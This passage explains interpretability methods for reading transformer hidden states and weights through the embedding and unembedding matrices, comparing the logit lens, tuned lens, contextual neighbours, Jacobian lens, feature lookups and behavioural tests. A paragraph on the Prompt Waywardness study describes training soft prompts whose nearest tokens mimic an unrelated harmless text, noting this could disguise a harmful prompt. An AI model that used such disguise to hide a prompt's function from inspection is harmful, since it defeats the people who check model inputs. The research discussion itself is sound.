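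Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, searched the input matrix for the tokens nearest to hidden states in a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. At the word "ashamed" in one review, the nearest token was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9, followed by "embarrassed" and "shame". At layer 10, BERT's separator token ranked above "ashamed", and by layer 11 "ashamed" was no longer among the five nearest tokens. In the last layer, the nearest token at many positions of the review was "scenery", which looks like a hub.

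Conti and colleagues conclude that hidden states become hard to interpret through the embedding from about layer 8. They base this on a single example, and BERT is a favourable case for W_E. BERT is trained mainly to fill in masked words, so its output at each position concerns the word at that position, and it does not have to turn "ashamed" into a different next word. In a decoder-only model, this change could happen much earlier, as it does in GPT-2.

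### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would add. Belrose and colleagues point out that these additions may be far from zero on average, in which case the model depends on them as a constant correction. Leaving out the correction shifts each token's score by its own fixed amount at every position, so the same tokens keep appearing at the top of the lists from early layers.

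GPT-Neo is the best-known example. The logit lens gives readable results for GPT-2, but in one passage that Belrose and colleagues tested, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried first running the hidden state through the model's last layer and then doing the lookup, but this helped only partly. The constant offset in GPT-Neo's token rows may explain part of the failure, because early hidden states still contain this offset, which adds a fixed score to every token.

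Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's logit-lens probability over a large amount of text and comparing the result with the average for the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A constant can't correct everything, because the directions that carry information also change with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia-12B. Two coordinates with very large values appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Without them, the covariance changed smoothly, with less similar matrices at layers further apart, though it often changed sharply at the last layer. Even gradual drift can make W_U fail at earlier layers. In a hypothetical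 model where a concept's direction turns by 5 degrees per layer, its cosine with its final direction is 0.64 ten layers before the end and zero eighteen layers before the end.

The tuned lens corrects both problems: its constant $b_\ell$ substitutes for the missing average, and its matrix $A_\ell$ undoes the drift. It had a much smaller bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better in all the model families tested. A map trained for one layer also worked fairly well on nearby layers. The more similar two layers' covariance matrices were, the less predictions worsened when one layer's map was used on the other (rank correlation −0.78). This is good evidence that the drift is real and mostly gradual.

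### Frequent tokens in early readouts

With the tuned lens, early layers give very common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) examines the top token at each layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of these early top tokens changed by the last layer.

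With the raw logit lens, by contrast, the early-layer lists consist mainly of tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The preference for frequent tokens therefore appears only with a trained map, and its training could produce that preference. If a hidden state contains no information about the next token, the map's best prediction is each token's overall frequency. A very common token such as "the" then ranks first at every position, even though "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text. Counting how often common tokens rank first therefore exaggerates how much probability they receive.

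Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens is biased towards frequent tokens. The average probability it assigned to each token in early layers was close to the final layer's average, so it did not give common tokens too much probability overall. They also trained a lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" counted a thousand times less in the loss, but "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. They conclude that the bias towards frequent tokens is in the hidden states themselves.

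The second test is not conclusive, because the map can't set the score of "the" on its own. It outputs one vector that determines all the scores, so if the output rows of frequent tokens are similar, training the map to predict "of" and "and" will also raise "the". A more cautious interpretation is that a linear map can extract little about the next token from the early layers. For labelling, it helps to divide each token's probability by its average at that layer. This removes "the", "of" and "and" from the list unless the hidden state gives them higher probabilities than usual.

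Gupta and colleagues also found that different kinds of token become readable at different depths. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the tuned-lens list around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Single-token answers to factual questions appeared around layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama, and the first token of longer answers appeared around layer 25. So even within one model, there is no single layer at which W_U starts to work.

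### Alternatives for the middle layers

In the middle layers, the hidden state may be too far from the input token's row in W_E for a nearest-token search to recover that token, and it may not yet be in a form that W_U can decode. Researchers then need either to map the hidden state into the space of one of these matrices or to compare it with a different set of reference vectors.

#### Trained maps

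Belrose and colleagues could train tuned lens maps for every layer of a model in under an hour on eight GPUs, and the maps transferred well to fine-tuned versions of the same model. The main risk of the tuned lens is that the map does some of the computing itself. At the input layer, the hidden state for "New" contains only that token's identity, yet a tuned lens can still return "York". No layer of the model has run at that point, so the link between the two words comes from the trained map.

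To test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that was important to the lens but not to the model. This supports the lens at that layer, but layer 18 is three quarters of the way through a 24-layer model, so the map has fewer remaining layers to approximate there than it does earlier in the model.

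Gupta and colleagues checked tuned-lens readings at middle depths by taking the hidden state from a question about sentiment and inserting it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they inserted it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change happened at about the depth where the valid answers filled the top places of the tuned-lens list. In Llama 3 8B the two depths did not match, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top of the list.

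A tuned lens also depends on having a sensible target. It learns to imitate the model's final prediction, which at an image position need not describe the image. When Krojer and colleagues trained it on image positions, the share of interpretable patches for OLMo-7B with CLIP fell from 34% to 25%, and in three other combinations it stayed below 11% with either lens.

Researchers can also train maps to recover the input token. Brunner and colleagues (2019), as recounted by Conti and colleagues, trained small networks to recover the original token from BERT's hidden states. They cautioned that a hidden state can remain traceable to its token even if it no longer represents the same information. A successful map shows that the token's identity is recoverable, but testing whether the model uses it requires a separate intervention.

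#### Contextual neighbours

Krojer and colleagues' method avoids the problem of drifting directions by comparing hidden states with other hidden states. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored up to 20 examples of each token at each of eight layers. A lookup can then return "stone tower with gold clocks" instead of a fragment. They examined 50 successful cases by hand, and in 64% of them the preceding words made the description more useful than the last word alone. The full collection takes up about 26 gigabytes, but using 1% of it reduced the share of interpretable patches only from 72% to 67%.

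The labels can only come from the collection, so a collection for text should resemble the text under study. About half of the neighbours were nouns, which Krojer and colleagues suspect partly reflects the captions. Many of the nearest neighbours of a hidden state at the word "plasma" will probably be other occurrences of "plasma". Leaving those out could show what else the state shares with other contexts, such as passages about physics or about blood.

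This method does not test whether the model uses the similarity. Two hidden states can be close because of sentence position or a shared component unrelated to the description. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied how their descriptions relate to a model's later behaviour.

#### Effects on later output

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a third option, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. It labels the activation with the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

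A simplified linear version shows how such a measure relates to the other lenses. Let $\bar J_\ell$ be the average matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at layer $\ell$. Apart from the final normalisation, the score of token $v$ for a direction $x$ is then

$$s_v = \tilde u_v \cdot \bar J_\ell\, x$$

where $\tilde u_v$ is the token's output row with the final gains folded in. If $\bar J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The tuned lens has a matrix in the same place but learns it by matching predictions. Suppose a component of the hidden state tends to accompany the word "war" but has no effect on later layers. The tuned lens may use that component to predict "war", whereas the derivative with respect to it is zero.

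However, averaging can hide a component's effect. If a component raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. A derivative also describes the effect of a small change, which may not predict the effect of removing a large component. And a direction's label can reflect its effect in other contexts, even if the direction has no effect in the text being examined.

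Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Gurnee and colleagues found the representations read by the Jacobian lens in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic reports that these representations are smaller in magnitude than others but causally affect performance on some tasks. When the researchers blocked them, Claude could still converse normally but lost higher-order abilities. Fluent speech, simple factual recall and correct grammar mostly do not involve them. The Jacobian lens may therefore label only a small part of a middle-layer hidden state.

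### Finding the useful layers in one model

Since models differ so much, it makes sense to measure the layers at which each matrix is useful before labelling anything. A few thousand token positions from ordinary text are enough for a first estimate.

1. At each layer, subtract the average hidden state and look up each state in the centred rows of W_E by cosine. Record how often the current token is among the ten nearest.
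2. Apply the logit lens to the original hidden states. Record how often the model's final top prediction is among the ten highest-scoring tokens.
3. Shuffle the hidden states between positions within each layer and repeat both counts. This shows how many matches come from common tokens and hubs alone.
4. Leave out positions where the current token and the final prediction are the same, since a match there can't distinguish the two roles.

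W_E is useful at layers where the first count is well above its shuffled value, and W_U is useful where the second count is well above its own. Where these ranges overlap, as they may, both lists are worth reading, the W_E list for the current token and the W_U list for the prediction. It also helps to count function words and content words separately, because predictions of function words form much earlier.

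If neither count is above its shuffled value, one of the alternatives is needed for that layer. A tuned lens suits questions about the next token, and contextual neighbours suit questions about what a state has in common with other passages. If the current token is no longer among the nearest tokens in W_E after the first block, the effective embeddings may still reveal it. The counts apply only to hidden states, so a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature from the same layer may require a different matrix.

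## Directions that read from the residual stream and directions that write to it

The choice of matrix depends on what a direction does in the model, as well as on its depth. A reading direction measures what is in the residual stream, while a writing direction adds something to it for later layers and the output to use.

A neuron in a feed-forward block has one of each, which Zhang and colleagues call its key weight $k$ and its value weight $v$. Without normalisation, the neuron computes

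$$a = \sigma(k\cdot x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,v$$

where $x$ is the stream, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $a$ is the neuron's activation. For $k$, the useful question is which contents of the stream make $a$ large. For $v$, it is what changes once $v$ is in the stream.

Other components also have separate directions for reading and writing. An attention head reads with its query, key and value matrices and writes with its output matrix. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature an encoder vector, which computes the activation, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction. Whether a vector reads or writes depends on how it is used. A probe's weights read from the stream, but they write to it if a researcher adds them as a steering vector.

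### Role and depth together

At a position where the current token is $s$, the stream is $x = e_s + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is everything the blocks have added. A reading direction therefore measures

$$k\cdot x = k\cdot e_s + k\cdot\Delta$$

A lookup of $k$ in W_E ranks tokens by the first term. In early layers, that term can determine whether a neuron fires. In later layers, the second term usually matters more, and W_E gives no information about it.

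Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the block's own gains $g$ have to go into the reading direction, which becomes $\tilde k = g \odot k$. In a model with RMSNorm and no position vectors, the first attention block then measures

$$\sqrt d\,\lVert\tilde k\rVert\,\cos(\tilde k, e_s)$$

apart from the tiny constant $\varepsilon$. Here a cosine lookup in W_E gives exactly the model's own ranking . By the first feed-forward block, attention has already added to the stream, and the list becomes an approximation.

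A writing direction $v$ with activation $a$ directly raises the logit of token $t$ by about $a\,\tilde u_t\cdot v / r$, where $\tilde u_t$ is the output row with the final gains folded in and $r$ is the typical size of a coordinate in the final hidden state. A dot-product lookup in W_U ranks tokens by this amount. But $v$ also changes what every later block reads, and the lookup omits those effects. They are small when $v$ is written in the last few layers, but can outweigh the direct effect when it is written in layer 2 of 32.

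| Role | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | W_E: which current tokens switch it on? | Neither: it responds mostly to what earlier blocks wrote | W_U, with caution: which forming predictions switch it on? |
| Writing | Neither, unless the vector imitates an input token, which W_E can show | W_U, for the direct effect only: which tokens does it raise before later layers act? | W_U: which tokens does it promote or suppress? |

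These answers come more from the equations than from measurements, which cover some cells well and others hardly at all. The answer about late reading is the least certain. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small reads predictions as they form, and McDougall and colleagues could represent those predictions by the tokens' output rows. But a hidden state that favours a token may not lie along that token's row, because the direction that changes a concept can differ from the one that measures it.

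### Projecting weights to the vocabulary

Geva and colleagues had already found that the value weights of feed-forward neurons often give readable tokens. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to the reading weights and to attention, mainly in the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. Their argument starts from a matrix $W$ with one row per token and a second matrix $M$ that undoes it, so that $MW$ is the identity. Then

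$$k\cdot x = k\cdot(MWx) = (M^\top k)\cdot(Wx)$$

The neuron's input can be written as a dot product between two lists of token scores, one for the hidden state and one for the key weight. In practice, Dar and colleagues used $Wk$ instead of $M^\top k$, because the top tokens given by an exact inverse represented the vector poorly.

This argument depends on the embedding and unembedding matrices being tied. If $Wx$ is a logit-lens reading of the hidden state, then $W$ has to be $W_U$. Dar and colleagues also gave a simpler justification. They treated a key weight as a detector and checked how strongly it responds to each input embedding, in which case $W$ has to be $W_E$. They pointed out that $W_U$ and $W_E$ are the same matrix in GPT-2. In an untied model, the two justifications lead to different token lists, and the simpler one gives the right matrix for an early reading direction.

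For an attention head, the value and output matrices combine into one $d \times d$ matrix $W_{VO}$, which takes what the head reads at one position and turns it into what it writes at another. Dar and colleagues scored every pair of tokens through it and found heads that link word parts, gendered words or places. In an untied model, the score for input token $s$ and output token $t$ should use both matrices:

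$$e_s^\top\, W_{VO}\, u_t$$

Nearest-token inspection of an attention head is most reliable when the head reads information close to the input embeddings and writes directly to the output. The matrix that sets a head's attention reads from the residual stream at both the query and key tokens, so W_E is the starting point for both.

The key and value weights of one neuron usually have different nearest tokens. In GPT-2, the two top-100 lists had at least 15 tokens in common for about 5% of neurons. This is far above chance, since two random lists would share about 0.2 tokens, but for the other 95% of neurons, each list misses most of the tokens in the other.

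Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then looked up which tokens matched the changes in the weights. Words such as "amazing" and "masterpiece" appeared for the weights that read but not for the weights that write, a difference they called curious. This is probably because the fine-tuned model ended in a classifier instead of W_U, so the weights that write no longer had to line up with any token's output row. The weights that read still had to detect words about films.

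Much has changed since 2022. Most of the larger current models are untied, and many use gated feed-forward blocks, as Zhang and colleagues note. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron has two reading directions, $k'$ and $k$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(k'\cdot x)\,(k\cdot x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. If $k'\cdot x$ is large and $k\cdot x$ is negative, the activation is negative, so the neuron writes $-v$ and promotes the tokens at the bottom of its W_U list. A researcher therefore has to look up both reading directions and check both ends of the writing list.

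### De-embeddings and paths from earlier features

The clearest use of $W_E$ on a reading direction is with transcoders. A transcoder approximates a feed-forward block's output from its input, using many features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$ and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a feature's de-embedding as $W_E f_{\text{enc}}$, whose entries measure how much each token's embedding would directly activate the feature.

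For one feature in the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Most of these are endings of Polish or other European surnames. GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, so this result doesn't show that W_E works better than W_U. The feature's encoder and decoder vectors still differ, and only the encoder vector determines when the feature fires.

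For later features, Dunefsky and colleagues followed the reading direction back to something that W_E could label. An earlier feature $i$ contributes to a later feature $j$ at the same position by

$$a_i\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big)$$

The decoder vectors of earlier features are the reference vectors for a later encoder vector, and they fill the empty middle cell in the table. If an attention head carries the information from another position, the researcher first passes the encoder vector backwards through that head's $W_{VO}$.

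Dunefsky and colleagues tested this without looking at any text that activated the feature. They traced a feature in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers back to first-layer features along the strongest paths. The de-embeddings of those features were semicolons at the current position, years just before it, surnames before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the later feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and the texts that activated it most did include citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is one of a few case studies, and they say more systematic analysis would strengthen the results. Looking up the later feature's encoder vector alone would probably have found the semicolon at most, since the rest of the pattern is at other positions.

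Dunefsky and colleagues also compared reading and writing for real features in the eleventh layer. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to predict a number above 37. For the three features whose activation varied most across such prompts, they plotted how strongly each two-digit number would activate the feature and how much the feature would raise that number's logit. The features responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years after it. The label "two-digit numbers" would be correct for both what the features read and what they write, but it would hide how they help the model predict a later year.

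### How well output tokens describe a feature

Multiplying W_U by a decoder vector gives a feature's logit weights, one for each token. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how useful these weights are for labelling features. They gave GPT-4o mini the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest weights and had it describe the feature. They compared this description with two others, one written from the texts that activated the feature most and one from the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature.

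Each description went through an input test and an output test. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of generated text, one made by amplifying this feature and two by amplifying others, and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

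The table shows the percentages of descriptions that passed the input test and the output test, in that order. The margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

| Description based on | Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | GPT-2 Small, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Top and bottom tokens in W_U | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
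| Measured logit changes | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three sources together | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

On the input side, the W_U tokens did much worse than the activating texts. A feature that fires on none of the ten sentences counts as a failure, so a score of 6% isn't below chance. On the output side, the two were about equal here, although the W_U description takes far less computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based descriptions capture a feature's effects better. That doesn't fit the first two columns above, but it does fit the residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, where the W_U description passed the output test 56.5% of the time and the activating-text description passed 49.2% of the time. For GPT-2's feed-forward features, no method did much better than guessing.

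Depth mattered as expected for a writing direction. The W_U descriptions scored lower on the output test in early layers and gradually improved.

#### A weak test of W_E against W_U

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried W_E in place of W_U, and encoder vectors in place of decoder vectors. They chose the decoder with W_U because it scored highest on the input test. This seems to contradict the rule for reading directions, by which an encoder vector looked up in W_E should best show what activates a feature.

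Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small each use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so only Llama 3.1 8B allows a comparison of W_E and W_U. On 320 Llama features, the decoder passed the input test 14% of the time with W_U and 12% with W_E, no detectable difference. A smaller comparison on 64 Llama features gave 27% for the decoder with W_U and 16% for the encoder with W_E, with wide and overlapping error ranges. Both samples covered every layer, but the rule favours W_E only in early layers. Neither comparison scored the matrices on the output test.

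The tokens nearest an encoder vector can also be unrelated to its feature. Suppose that a feature appears in the stream as (1, 0) and another common feature appears as (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that responds to the first and ignores the second has to point along (1, −0.75). Tokens near (0, −1) then rank higher in its list only because the encoder is cancelling the second feature. The decoder vector (1, 0) doesn't have this problem, so for sparse autoencoders it is worth looking up both vectors in W_E.

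#### When the two sides differ

For 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the description based on activating texts with the one based on W_U. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the W_U description was a broader version of the one based on texts, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. Since the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, agreement among all features is probably lower.

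One example is a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Its inputs and outputs together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that researchers train while keeping the model's weights fixed, then put in front of the embedded input. Because these vectors take the place of token embeddings, researchers can look up each one's nearest tokens in W_E. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) does this by cosine similarity for prompts trained on T5 models.

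The five tokens nearest a trained vector were often closely related, such as "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", or "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not give such groups, so the trained vectors probably lay near words.

When Lester and colleagues initialized a prompt vector from the name of an output class, that name usually stayed among its neighbours. This could be because training didn't move the vector far. But class names could also appear among the neighbours of prompts initialized from random vectors or unrelated words, which is better evidence that training can bring vectors close to them. The prompts still made little sense when read as a sequence. *Efficient and Effective Prompt Tuning via Prompt Decomposition and Compressed Outer Product* (2025) later reported that soft-prompt tokens disperse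 during training and lack meaningful interactions with each other, which is consistent with readable words that don't form an instruction.

#### Prompts with a misleading text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can be readable and still say nothing about what the prompt does. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks while pulling each vector towards the embedding of a chosen word:

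$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \gamma \times \text{squared distance to the chosen text}$$

The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the tokens nearest by dot product reproduced the chosen text with an average overlap score of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by 0.6% to 2.0% relative to unconstrained prompts. On the fifth task, which classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. For one prompt that rated film reviews, the nearest tokens formed a line of code that keeps a number between two limits. That prompt reached 50.5% accuracy, while unconstrained prompts for the same task averaged 50.3%.

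Prompts that spelled out the correct task description did no better than the unrelated texts, losing 1.6% on average compared with about 1.4%. The drop in performance from the constraint also shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest on one task.

This is possible because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and a deep network can turn small differences between them into very different outputs. The nearest token may also account for little of the vector. In GPT-2 Large's 1,280-dimensional space, a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, but it leaves 91% of the vector's squared length perpendicular to that token's row.

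Khashabi and colleagues' result shows that a list of nearest tokens from W_E can't prove what a prompt does, even when every token is a sensible word. It doesn't show that an ordinary soft prompt has misleading neighbours, because they built these prompts on purpose, starting each one at the text it was meant to imitate. They point out that someone could use this method to hide a harmful prompt behind a harmless text. The same caution applies to any vector that a researcher optimises at the input, because its closeness to a row of W_E is good evidence that the model treats the two similarly only if no training has made the remaining difference matter.

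### A behavioural test for each side

A lookup predicts something about the model's behaviour, and a researcher can check that prediction directly.

The input test checks a reading direction.

1. Take the top ten or twenty tokens from the W_E list and merge the spelling variants.
2. Put each token into several short, neutral sentences and record the feature's activation at that token. For a probe, use the probe's score.
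3. Repeat this with tokens of similar frequency from the middle of the ranking.

The listed tokens should activate the feature more often and more strongly than other tokens do. If they don't, the feature may still respond to them in the right context. For example, the citation feature in GPT-2 Small might not fire on a semicolon in an ordinary sentence, even though semicolons are part of what it detects.

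Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a looser version of this test on 1,850 "dead" Gemma 2 2B features, which had not fired on any text in a reference dataset. They prompted the model with sentences based on each feature's output-based descriptions and with random combinations of its listed tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successful cases, one listed token after the start-of-text marker was enough. The residual-stream result suggests that a feature's output tokens often contain information about what activates it. But each feature got about 1,600 prompts, and without a comparison using random tokens it is unclear how many features would have fired anyway.

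The output test checks a writing direction.

1. Add the direction to the stream at its own layer, at a strength that the feature reaches on real text.
2. Record the change in every token's logit over a few dozen ordinary prompts, and subtract the average change across the vocabulary.
3. Repeat this with random directions of the same length and a realistic spread.

The listed tokens should rise more than they do with the random directions. A large enough push in any direction damages the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the strength of their pushes by how far the next-token probabilities moved, measured by KL divergence, with targets of 0.25 and 0.5. Doubling these targets made the text more degenerate, and in one case it consisted largely of the word "purchase".

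Passing this test is much stronger evidence for a direction from an early or middle layer than for one just before the final normalisation, where the test nearly repeats the lookup. If other tokens rise instead of the listed ones, the measured changes make a better list than the lookup. Gur-Arieh and colleagues produced their third type of description this way.

### One feature through both lookups and both tests

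This example uses an invented feature and illustrative numbers. The feature belongs to a transcoder at layer 4 of an untied 32-layer model and fires when its input exceeds 2. Nearest-token inspection compares its encoder vector with the token vectors in W_E and its decoder vector with those in W_U.

| Token near the encoder in W_E | Direct contribution | Activation predicted from the token alone | Activation in the input test |
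|---|---|---|---|
| trade | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| bidding | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| itution | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| culture | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| comparison tokens | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four listed tokens activate the feature, slightly more than their embeddings alone would predict, so the earlier layers must add a little to the activation. Those layers reduce the activation for the fourth token, the fragment "itution", which should be removed from the list.

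| Token near the decoder in W_U | Direct logit change | Logit change in the output test |
|---|---|---|
| war | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| battle | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| supernat | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| wars | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| comparison tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If random directions move these tokens by no more than 0.2, "war", "wars" and "battle" pass. "Supernat" fails and may be a hub. For "war" and "wars", the measured changes are several times larger than the direct ones, so most of the effect comes through later layers. The lookup could have missed words that rise only through those layers. If "truce", for example, has no direct change but rises by 0.7 in the test, the feature promotes words about conflict more generally. Its label should then cover both the words it fires on, such as "trade" and "bidding", and the words about conflict that it promotes.

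The two tests don't show that both parts work together in ordinary text. To test this, the researcher can run the model on "The two firms began a bidding", set the feature's activation to zero and measure the change in the logit of "war". A fall of 0.6, for example, would mean that the feature contributes to the prediction. If the logit doesn't change, other parts of the model produce "war" without the feature, even though both halves of the label are correct.
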